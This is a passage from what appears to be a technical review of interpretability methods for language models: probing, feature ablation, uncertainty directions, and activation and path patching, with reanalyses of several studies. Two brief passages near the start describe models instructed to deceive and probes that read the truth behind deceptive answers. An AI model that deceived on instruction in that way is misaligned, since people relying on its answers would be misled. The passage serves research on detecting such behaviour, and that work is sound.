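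A probe may also read a signal best from a direction that has little influence on behaviour. In a version of Gemma that followed an instruction to deceive rivals, Jayabahu compared two probe directions at layer 32, about 53 degrees apart. The first came from ally prompts only, and the second from both ally and rival prompts, which made it the better readout of the truth. On trials where the bit was 1, steering along the first direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%, while steering along the second moved it only between 37% and 52%.

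### From a direction to its features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the features behind a direction that affects behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to label true or false. Removing a known truth direction at layer 20 flipped its answer on 18.1% of the statements.

The researchers then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the truth direction, and separately by how sensitive the gap between the "True" and "False" logits was to each feature. The two rankings had little in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 12.1% of answers, compared with 6.8% for the 16 best-aligned features and 0.7% for 16 random ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, which the researchers required before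 interpreting a flip.

The comparison with the best-aligned features is more convincing than the one with random features. Most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given statement, so removing 16 random ones changes almost nothing. Removing the best-aligned set took away more of the activation than removing the effective set did (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%) but still flipped fewer answers. The gap in flipped answers was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. In that test, removing features high on both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features high on alignment alone.

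Nearly all the flipped answers changed from "True" to "False". In one test on 800 statements, 86 changed in that direction and 4 changed from "False" to "True". Subtracting features that are usually active pushes the logits in a fixed direction, and a constant push towards "False" could produce much of this pattern even if the features didn't distinguish true statements from false ones. Replacing each feature's strength with its average would test this.

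In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested how removing features affects a model's expressions of uncertainty. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories about an object hidden in one of three boxes. If the story ruled out two boxes, the model should say that the object "is" in the third, and if it ruled out only one, that the object "might" be there. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. From layers 20 to 29, they selected features that were more active in one kind of story and also pushed the model's next word towards the matching "is" or "might".

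Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features reduced the rate of correct answers from 99% to 0% on stories where the model had correctly expressed uncertainty. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features on the other stories left the rate at 100%, and suppressing random features made no difference on either set of stories. The first result is strong evidence that the uncertainty features are necessary for the model to produce "might" in this task.

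Features specific to certainty contributed almost nothing to the logit of "is". Most of that logit came from features active in both kinds of story, which the experiment did not remove. The second result therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use the evidence for certainty. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model makes a plain assertion by default and that a small set of features overrides this default.

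The same 20 uncertainty features had uneven effects on other ways of expressing doubt. Tripling their strength changed 30 of 82 wrongly confident answers to "I don't know", so they do more than select the words "might" and "could". But when the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, tripling them lowered only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings of 5. The model already gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 in those cases, which left little room for change. A test that used only these ratings would have missed the features' control over wording.

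### Separate axes for separate kinds of uncertainty

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, conclude that a single linear feature governs verbal uncertainty, which is how much doubt an answer's wording conveys. They had another model rate the doubt in answers to factual questions. At each layer, they then subtracted the average activation for questions with assertive answers from the average for questions with doubtful ones. Adding the resulting direction made answers more hesitant in three model families, and subtracting it made them more assertive.

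These steering results show that one direction is enough to change the wording, but not whether it is the only one, because the researchers did not project it out and look for others. Steering also had a much larger effect than random vectors on one question set, but only a slightly larger effect on another. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B on answers likely to be false, the rate of confidently worded false answers on NQ-Open fell from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random vectors lowered it to 35.2%. On TriviaQA, steering lowered the rate from 23.3% to 19.0%, and random vectors lowered it to 20.1%.

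Verbal uncertainty often differs from uncertainty about the answer itself. Ji and colleagues measured uncertainty about the answer with semantic entropy. They sampled several answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy over the groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. Part of the gap comes from how semantic entropy is computed. If a model answers "I don't know" every time, its semantic entropy is zero because all its answers mean the same thing, even though its verbal uncertainty is as high as possible. The model declined to answer 43% of the PopQA questions, which probably explains some of the very low correlation there.

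Uncertainty about an answer can itself have different sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty from randomness that more knowledge would not remove. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the standard decomposition for an outcome y, an input x and unknown parameters θ:

H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

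The first term is the average entropy that would remain if one knew θ, and the second is how much learning θ would reduce the entropy. For example, one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The next toss of either coin has 1 bit of entropy, which is all aleatoric for the fair coin and all epistemic for the other. After one toss, the next toss of the fair coin still has 1 bit of entropy, while that of the other coin has none.

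The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is harder to apply to language models. The formula requires a distribution over parameters, which nobody has for a language model because its parameters are fixed after training. The boundary also depends on what counts as an outcome. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) classes variation among correct phrasings as aleatoric, but that variation disappears if the outcome is an answer's meaning. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) describes the two-way split as too crude for language models.

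Even a rough split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can make an ablation incomplete. Suppose a model holds epistemic uncertainty e and aleatoric uncertainty a in two entries, h = (e, a). A probe for total uncertainty reads the direction (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves ((e − a)/2, (a − e)/2). Across prompts where e and a vary independently and by similar amounts, a new linear probe can no longer recover the total. But in a task where a is constant and only e changes, the remaining entries still track e perfectly. In the reference model for the Pythia task, the labels have a constant error rate, and uncertainty varies mostly with how informative the examples are. Removing a direction fitted on more varied prompts could therefore leave the uncertainty in this task recoverable.

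Researchers could test whether the axes are separate using prompts like the two-coin example. If ignorance has its own axis, removing that axis should make a model worse at learning from the first toss of the unknown coin, without changing its 50% prediction before that toss or its predictions for the fair coin. Ji and colleagues leave to future work how models represent uncertainty from different causes, such as ignorance and underspecified questions.

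### Does removing enough directions break any behaviour?

Removing as many perpendicular directions as the activation has dimensions leaves the same vector of zeros for every input. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that INLP moves towards this limit with every round, because each projection shrinks the activation.

Elazar and colleagues measured how serious the problem is in BERT, an older language model with 768-dimensional activations. They erased grammatical properties from its final layer and compared the effect on word prediction with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. BERT's word prediction accuracy was 94% before any removal.

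| Property erased | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The first row supports the objection. Random removal already destroyed most of the model's ability, so the further five-point loss is weak evidence that the model uses grammatical relations. In the third row, however, random removal lowered the score by about four points, while erasing the coarse part of speech lowered it by 32. The last row is a null result for a property that a probe had predicted with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label.

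That null result held only when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was masked, erasing the directions that encode the start of a phrase lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions, so BERT may use this information slightly when it can't see the word.

Elazar and colleagues also tested whether the missing property explained the damage by giving the model the property's correct value and retraining its output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for the coarse part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the largest removal had also erased other information. INLP is partly responsible for such side effects. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that INLP makes random changes to the activations and that mean projection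 and LEACE remove a property more selectively.

Removing the same number of random directions can be far too weak a control. In one set of Pythia's value vectors, the first two principal components accounted for nearly all the variance, whereas two random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space would account for about 0.2% on average. Removing the first two components could therefore badly disrupt that attention layer's output while the control had almost no effect, whether or not the model uses uncertainty. A fairer control would remove about the same amount of variance.

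The number of directions removed doesn't alone determine the damage. In the bracket-matching transformers, Sharma and colleagues found that removing a few directions aligned with a distance probe had almost no effect, while removing random subspaces of the same size did substantial harm. Tiwari and colleagues found that the flip rate rose to 31% when they removed 96 features. It fell to 10% when they removed 126 because the last features pushed the answer the other way, a drop that general damage would not normally cause.

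The objection applies only to positive results. If removing many directions leaves behaviour unchanged, the number removed makes the null result stronger, provided that newly trained probes confirm the information is gone. For Pythia, the most useful test would remove just enough directions that neither linear nor nonlinear probes could predict entropy from the edited activations. If calibration stayed intact, this would show that it doesn't need the signal at this site. If calibration got worse, the test would at least have removed no more than it had to.

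## How activation patching works and why it can disagree with ablation

Activation patching takes its replacement values from another prompt, so a researcher can choose which difference between the two prompts to test. Ablation does not allow this choice. The two methods can disagree about the same component, and some of that disagreement follows from simple arithmetic.

### Choose, record, replace, measure

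A patching experiment needs two prompts and three forward passes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and records the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt. They then run the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation with the one recorded at the same layer and token position. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", the recorded activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers and positions.

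The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that patching from "The Louvre is in" tests where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation tests where it handles the language. Neither test would reveal a component that does the same thing on both of its prompts. To test for uncertainty, a researcher could use two word-labelling prompts with the same words and number of examples, one with labels that fit the words' meanings and one with labels that conflict with them.

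The usual measure of success is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch restores:

recovery = (patched − corrupt) ÷ (clean − corrupt)

Here "clean" is the output on the prompt that produces the behaviour, and "corrupt" is the output on the contrasting prompt. Suppose the "positive" logit exceeds the "negative" one by 1.45 on the clean prompt and by 0.25 on the corrupt prompt. If patching a clean activation into the corrupt run raises the lead to 1.15, the recovery is (1.15 − 0.25) ÷ (1.45 − 0.25) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean output. Recovery can also be negative or exceed 1. It becomes unstable when the clean and corrupt outputs are close, because a tiny shift is then a large share of the gap.

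Measuring recovery on predictive entropy can be misleading. Suppose the logit difference between two labels is 1.45 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one, which gives entropies of about 0.70 bits and 1 bit. A patch that changes the logit difference to −1.45 also gives about 0.70 bits, so the recovery measured on entropy is 1 even though the model now favors the opposite answer. The recovery measured on the logit difference is −1.

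Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, partly because probabilities respond unevenly to changes in the logits. But they warn that the logit difference can rise when a patch merely damages the model. On a corrupt prompt, the model often gives the wrong answer a high probability, so any patch that makes its output more uniform will appear to help. Checking each answer's logit separately can reveal this.

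### Why the direction of the patch matters

Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupt run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies an activation from the corrupt run into the clean run to test whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary for the behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results for the same component.

Suppose signals from components A and B can make a model say "might". Both components send their signal in the clean run, and neither does in the corrupt run. The model needs both signals in an AND arrangement but only one in an OR arrangement.

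| Arrangement | Clean run | Corrupt run | Denoise A only | Noise A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | "might" | "is" | "is" | "is" |
| A OR B | "might" | "is" | "might" | "might" |

Under AND, denoising A has no effect because B's signal is still missing, but noising A changes the answer. Under OR, denoising A restores "might", but noising A has no effect because B's signal is still present. Using only noising would therefore miss both components of an OR arrangement, just as ablating one of two copies can miss both.

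Denoising can also miss components early in a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron's output restores the answer, because the model computed that output from intact inputs. Denoising the head's output doesn't, because the neuron still receives the wrong word in place of "Peace". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

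Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact formula for the disagreement. The denoising effect is the denoised output minus the corrupt output, and the noising effect is the clean output minus the noised one. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term:

interaction = clean − noised − denoised + corrupt

If "might" counts as 1 and "is" as 0, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. The interaction is zero if the effects of the component and of the rest of the model add up. Otherwise, its size depends on how much the change of prompt alters the component, how much it alters everything that bypasses the component, and how nonlinear the later layers are.

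The interaction can be large enough to change which components look important. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, one head that copies the right name had a denoising effect of 2.58 logits, the largest of all 144 heads. Its interaction was −2.28, so its noising effect was 0.29, which ranked twelfth. Heads that detect the repeated name had clear effects under noising but almost none under denoising. The corrupt prompts contained no repeated name, so these heads' clean outputs were of little use on their own.

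Disagreement tended to be smaller when the two prompts were more alike. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings from noising and denoising correlated at 0.996 in GPT-2 Small. On the name task with different names and no repetition, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. An uncertainty experiment that compares a prompt with no examples to one with eight could therefore give very different results in the two directions. Changing a single label should reduce the disagreement, but it will also reduce the clean–corrupt gap and make recovery noisier.

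Patching whole groups of components can be just as counterintuitive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the known name-completion circuit with their corrupt values, and the correct name's lead fell by 4.75 logits. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the lead by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was corrupted. No single number describes their contribution, because even its sign depends on the state of the rest of the model.

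### What path patching adds

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for every later component at once, so it cannot show which of them passes the effect on. Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives and leaves the inputs to all the others unchanged.

Suppose component A writes a signal that directly adds 1 to the logit for "might", and component B takes that signal as input and adds another 0.5. Patching A changes the logit by 1.5. Patching A while holding B at its original output isolates the direct path and changes the logit by 1. Giving only B the patched signal isolates the path through B and changes the logit by 0.5. If A affected the output only through B, patching the direct path would change the logit by 0.

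An uncertainty signal may influence stated confidence through a later component that chooses the number, or it may directly change the probability of certain number tokens. Patching the signal alone would give the same result in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them, but it doesn't identify what information the path carries, because the patched signal may contain more than uncertainty.

### The patching–ablation identity

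Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows why patching a component can change a decision when ablating it doesn't. His simplified model has several carriers, which are components that each write some amount along a fixed direction. The decision depends on the sign of a readout,

s = b + Σ βᵢαᵢ

where αᵢ is the level of carrier i on the current prompt, βᵢ is how strongly that carrier affects the readout, and b is everything else. The donor is the prompt that supplies the activation, and the receiver is the prompt whose run the researcher changes.

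Patching carrier i replaces its receiver level with its donor level. All the other terms stay the same, so

change from patching = βᵢ(αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(receiver))

Ablating the carrier replaces its receiver level with zero, so

change from ablation = −βᵢαᵢ(receiver)

Patching therefore depends on the difference in level between the two prompts, while ablation depends on how far the receiver's level is from zero. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

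Suppose two carriers with β = 1 and b = 0 each have a level of 3 in the donor and −1 in the receiver. The donor's readout is then 6 and the receiver's is −2.

| Intervention on the receiver | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Readout | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 | Negative |
| Patch carrier 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | Positive |
| Patch carrier 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | Positive |
| Ablate carrier 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Negative |
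| Ablate carrier 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Negative |

Either patch flips the decision, but neither ablation does, even though no component compensates for the ablation. The patch adds 4 to the readout because it brings in strong opposing evidence, while the ablation adds only 1 because it removes weak existing evidence.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose b = −4 and a single carrier has a level of 5 on both prompts, so both readouts are 1. Patching the carrier changes nothing, but ablating it lowers the readout to −4 and flips the decision. If a positive readout meant high stated confidence, ablation would make this carrier look essential even though it contains no information about which prompt is more certain.

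The same formula covers mean ablation, because replacing a carrier's level with any value v changes the readout by βᵢ(v − αᵢ(receiver)). In the two-carrier example, the average level over the two prompts is 1, so mean ablation of one carrier changes the readout by 2 and brings it to 0, which is on the boundary.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the researcher ablates a carrier on both prompts and compares the results. Removing carrier 1 changes the donor's readout from 6 to 3 and the receiver's from −2 to −1, so the gap shrinks from 8 to 4. Patching the same carrier gives a recovery of 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, so both methods attribute half of the gap to it.

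This is relevant to Pythia-410M because Agarwal and colleagues removed the entropy axis on every prompt and measured calibration across prompts, so their null result doesn't depend on whether a single decision crossed a threshold. The identity does not apply exactly because entropy is not a linear readout, but by itself it gives little reason to expect that patching the same coordinate would have revealed a large hidden effect.

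### Where the additive model fails

The derivation assumes that carriers write along fixed directions, that changing one does not affect the others, and that the decision depends on a linear function of their sum. In a real transformer, self-repair and the final normalization can break these assumptions, and stated confidence can depend on several tokens.

Khemais works out the error for an attention head followed by an MLP in the same layer. Ablating the head changes the MLP's input and may therefore change its output, which the additive model does not account for. If the researcher ablates only the MLP, and the layer feeds directly into the readout, the error is zero. This error cannot arise within one of Pythia's parallel layers, but the outputs of later layers can still change in response to an ablation.

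He tested the theory on small transformers that he trained to look up values by key. In one format the prompt showed the key itself, and in another it showed a coded version that the model had to translate first. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP from one format into the other gave a median recovery of 1.04 and flipped 85% of answers. After he ablated the weights that feed this site, the model still answered 57% of the coded prompts correctly. Nearly all of its errors came from reading the code literally, so the ablation had damaged the translation rule but not the lookup.

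The patch replaced the MLP's whole output, while Khemais's weight edits generally removed only a few directions estimated from the differences between formats, so the two results aren't entirely comparable. Some of the accuracy that remained after the edits could come from information outside those directions.

He also links recovery above 1 to redundancy, but the additive model does not support this. In that model, a carrier's recovery is its share of the total gap, so two identical carriers each have a recovery of 0.5. A carrier's recovery can exceed 1 only if something else pushes the readout the other way. In a real network, a nonlinear response could also raise recovery above 1.

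Across 39 ablations, the additive model predicted the network's answers less well when the interaction between components was larger (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that seemed to clearly separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed when applied to all 39. The size of the interaction therefore helps us judge how far to trust the additive model, but it does not provide a fixed threshold.

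### How a subspace patch can create a pathway

Patching one direction is more specific than patching a whole activation, but it can change behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

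output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit contains x but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third contains x and carries it to the output.

Suppose the receiver's input is 1 and the donor's is 5. Their hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The researcher patches the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected and dormant units. The donor's coordinate along it is 5/√2 and the receiver's is 1/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0). The receiver's activations become (3, 2, 1), and its output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

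The output now matches the donor's exactly, even though the third unit, which normally carries x, has not changed. The disconnected unit's value differed between the prompts, and the patch moved part of that difference into the dormant unit. The matching output could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the patch changed the place where the network stores x.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They looked for a direction that represents which of two names comes first. To find it, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by optimizing how well patching it changes the output. They measured the percentage of the right name's logit lead that each patch removed, so a value above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

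| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, which is suspicious because patching the whole activation had almost none. The single-direction patch broke up the natural combination of values that the whole patch preserved. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which the MLP's output matrix ignores, also eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction worked nearly as well without its disconnected part, so it passed this check.

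Whether such a result is an illusion is open to dispute. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates of their tiny network makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one, so the distinction there is artificial. But they argue that in a real transformer the same rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues from that year among the counterarguments to such critiques.

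The risk is greatest when researchers choose a direction because patching it changes stated confidence, since this can select a direction that works through a dormant pathway. Agarwal and colleagues chose their entropy axis for its variance, so they could not have introduced this problem by optimizing for an effect on the output. To check a learned confidence direction, a researcher can also patch the whole activation, remove any part of the direction that later weights ignore, and test whether the edited component still produces values that occur on ordinary prompts.

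### Whole activations carry other information

Patching a whole activation keeps the values at a site together, but it also transfers everything that differs between the two prompts at that site. If the donor is a question the model can answer and the receiver is one it can't, the patch may carry over the donor's answer, topic and wording along with the model's confidence. Higher stated confidence in the patched run could then result from the familiar answer rather than from the confidence representation.

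One control uses donors that have the same answer as the receiver but different confidence, and another uses donors that have a different answer but the same confidence. If the patch transfers confidence specifically, only the donors with different confidence should change the receiver's confidence.

Results from late patches need particularly careful interpretation. At the last token position, the residual stream after the final layer completely determines the logits, so replacing it with the donor's always reproduces the donor's next-token output. Recovery is therefore 1 for any behaviour measured on that token, which shows that the donor's output has reached the last step but not how the model produced it.

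### Limits of learned alignments

Researchers also use patching to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They choose one of the algorithm's intermediate variables, such as "the evidence favours positive", and learn a map that places this variable in some coordinates of the activation. They swap those coordinates between prompts and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

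Sutter and colleagues prove that this test becomes trivial if the map can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer retains enough information to identify the input, and that for each output, every layer has some activation that can produce it. The network also needs enough neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

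Roughly, the proof works because an unrestricted map can recover the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give that output. The swap then succeeds even if the network never computed the intermediate variable.

In practice, interchange accuracy can be high even when a model has not learned the task. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible nonlinear maps for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a name-completion task. The maps reached essentially perfect interchange accuracy even when the models had random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

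The theorem does not cover linear maps, and it doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn a suitable map from limited data. But the maps reached high accuracy on random models even on examples that were not used to fit them, so testing on new examples is not a sufficient safeguard. A study that learns an alignment for uncertainty should also fit the same kind of map to a randomly initialized copy of the model. If the alignment works equally well there, it is not evidence that the trained model uses the proposed variable.

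Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test stricter, but a negative result may then mean only that the model uses the variable in a nonlinear form.

### What a null result from one direction means

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) report in *Encoded but Not Decoded* that steering along a probe direction had no effect, but patching did. They asked models who is supposed to act in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where the answer is John, although Mary is closer to the verb "leave". When asked directly, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct chose the right person only 25% of the time, but a linear probe recovered the answer from its activations with 90% accuracy.

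They steered the model along a probe direction at layer 16, using up to five times the normal standard deviation. This corrected none of 18 wrong answers and reversed none of 14 right answers to sentences like "John told Mary to leave". They also replaced activations at three token positions with activations from other sentences of the same kind. They measured how often a wrong answer was fixed by patching from a sentence the model had answered correctly, minus how often it was fixed by patching from one the model had answered wrongly. The difference peaked at 0.37 at layer 26.

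The two interventions were at different layers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of using a single direction. Patching at layer 20 also had almost no benefit (−0.05). In the two models without instruction tuning, patching worked best at or near the layer where the probe worked best, while in the two instruction-tuned models it worked best ten layers later. Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moved the usable form of the information to later layers.

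The probe direction may also have been the wrong target. When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs missing from the probes' training data, accuracy on "promise"-type sentences dropped sharply in every model except the largest, Qwen3-14B Instruct. The smaller model's probe may therefore have relied partly on the verb itself. Steering would then have strengthened information about the verb without changing the model's representation of who should leave.

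*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) provides a closer comparison because it tested both kinds of intervention at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered yes-or-no questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Changing the activation's coordinate along one direction, even by two standard deviations, moved accuracy by at most 0.025. Replacing the whole last-token activation with one from a matched common-sense question raised accuracy from 0 to 0.571 on 42 questions that the model had answered incorrectly.

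That result shows that other dimensions at the same site could change the answer, but not that they carried the model's reasoning about causes. The patch was late in the model, so it may largely have copied the donor's "Yes" or "No". The researchers had also selected questions that the model answered wrongly, so a patch that made the answers random would have raised accuracy to about 0.5. Activations from random donors did much worse, so pure randomness is an unlikely explanation.

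The direction that had not changed the answers did affect another measure. Ding and Zhang compared the model's next-token distributions on pairs of prompts with cause and effect swapped. Removing the direction reduced the difference between the distributions by 96%, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. A direction that has no effect with one intervention and output may therefore still have an effect with another.

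A useful next experiment on Pythia would be to patch the whole value vector at layer 12 between prompts that differ in uncertainty but are otherwise well matched, at every position where the model could use it, and compare the effect with swapping only the entropy coordinate between the same prompts. If the whole patch changed predictive entropy and the coordinate swap did not, the null result would apply to the chosen axis but not to the site. If neither had an effect, the site would probably not carry the difference on its own, though noising and denoising could still give different results. If only the coordinate swap had an effect, the most likely explanation would be a dormant pathway like the one in GPT-2 Small.

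## Patching experiments on stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues asked when a language model computes the confidence it states. Under their just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes it from the question and answer only when prompted for a rating. Under their cached retrieval hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result, and retrieves it if a rating is needed.

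The two hypotheses make different predictions about tokens that come before the request. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so activations at these positions cannot depend on the request. If changing one of them raises or lowers the rating in a way that depends on confidence, the model must have computed something relevant before it was asked.

### The prompt and the sites

Gemma 3 27B answered general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and got 77.4% right. In a separate run, the researchers showed it each question with its own answer and asked for one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Each rating begins with a different token, so one forward pass is enough to identify the model's choice. The ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

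| Site | Position in the prompt | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer colon | Last token before the answer | Produces the first token of the answer |
| Newline | Right after the answer | Comes after the answer but before the request |
| Next token | Right after the newline | Control |
| Final colon | Last token of the prompt | Produces the rating |

The prompt first tells the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave earlier. The newline comes after that sentence, so the model could be assessing the answer because the prompt presents it for review. In the run that produced the answers, the confidence instructions came at the start. Neither run resembles an ordinary conversation, in which nothing hints at a review. The experiments can therefore show that Gemma assesses an answer before the request for confidence, but not that it does so whenever it answers a question.

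### Steering, restoring and ablating the newline

To find a confidence direction, the researchers subtracted the average activation on 25 trials with the lowest ratings from the average on 25 trials with the highest. Gemma answered correctly in all 50, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

Adding this direction at the newline raised stated confidence, and subtracting the direction lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. Both hypotheses predict an effect at the final colon, but only cached retrieval predicts one at the newline, at earlier layers than at the colon. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline, the answer colon or the first token of the answer. It worked at the last token of the answer, but the researchers left that site out of most later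 tests because it is part of the answer.

They then tested whether the activation at the newline could restore confidence after they destroyed the information in the answer. For 200 answers with high ratings, they replaced the embedding of every answer token with an average from other trials, and Gemma's rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the newline, at layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% at the next token.

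For an answer originally rated 0.85, a recovery of 24.3% would raise confidence from 0.05 to about 0.24, which is still in the class "Chances are slight". Restoring the newline was therefore enough to recover only part of the rating, which isn't surprising because the answer tokens and everything else that drew on them stayed corrupted. Restoring the final colon at late layers brought back almost all of the confidence, which a late patch at the last token must do.

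Mean ablation gave a weaker version of the same pattern. The researchers replaced the newline's activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, one layer at a time. This partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25, while ablating the next token had no effect.

They argue that this average does not represent medium confidence, just as averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give "mediocre". But their steering results suggest that confidence varies fairly smoothly along one direction, so an average over equal numbers of high- and low-confidence trials should lie near the middle of it. Some of the disruption may therefore come from pushing every rating towards the middle. For this test, they measured how often the first token changed and how far its logit lead fell, which cannot distinguish a shift towards the middle from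 general disruption.

### Swapping newlines between questions

None of these experiments shows that the newline holds confidence specifically. It may hold the answer itself, which the model could use at later tokens to work out a rating.

Kumaran and colleagues moved the newline's activation from a donor question to a recipient question, leaving the recipient's own question and answer in place. Donor and recipient could each have high or low confidence, which gives four combinations. They paired the same 400 high-confidence recipients with both kinds of donor, and did the same with 400 low-confidence recipients. They also matched donors and recipients for question and answer length.

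Swapping in a donor's activation at the newline brings in content from another prompt, which may itself disturb the recipient's confidence rating. If the newline held only answer content, that disturbance should be about the same for high-confidence and low-confidence donors. Suppose high-confidence donors lower the rating by 0.05 on average and low-confidence donors lower it by 0.30. The 0.05 measures general disruption, and the additional 0.25 must come from the donor's confidence or something that varies with it.

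The ratings moved towards the donor's confidence in both directions, and by more than in the same-confidence swaps. The effect peaked at layer 26. Swapping the next token had no such effect, and swapping the final colon had one only at later layers. This is the best evidence in the study that the newline carries confidence, because the donor's answer was usually irrelevant to the recipient's question. For example, an activation from a low-confidence answer about opera gives the model no reason to doubt a correct answer about football, unless it also contains something like "this answer is doubtful".

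The swap does not show what that something is. High-confidence donors probably differ from low-confidence ones in other ways, such as how well known their subject is, how probable the answer's tokens were, and whether the answer was correct. Matching for length doesn't remove these differences, and swapping the whole activation transfers all of them. The researchers derived the confidence direction used for steering only from correct answers, so correctness is unlikely to explain the steering result, but they did not restrict the swap to correct answers.

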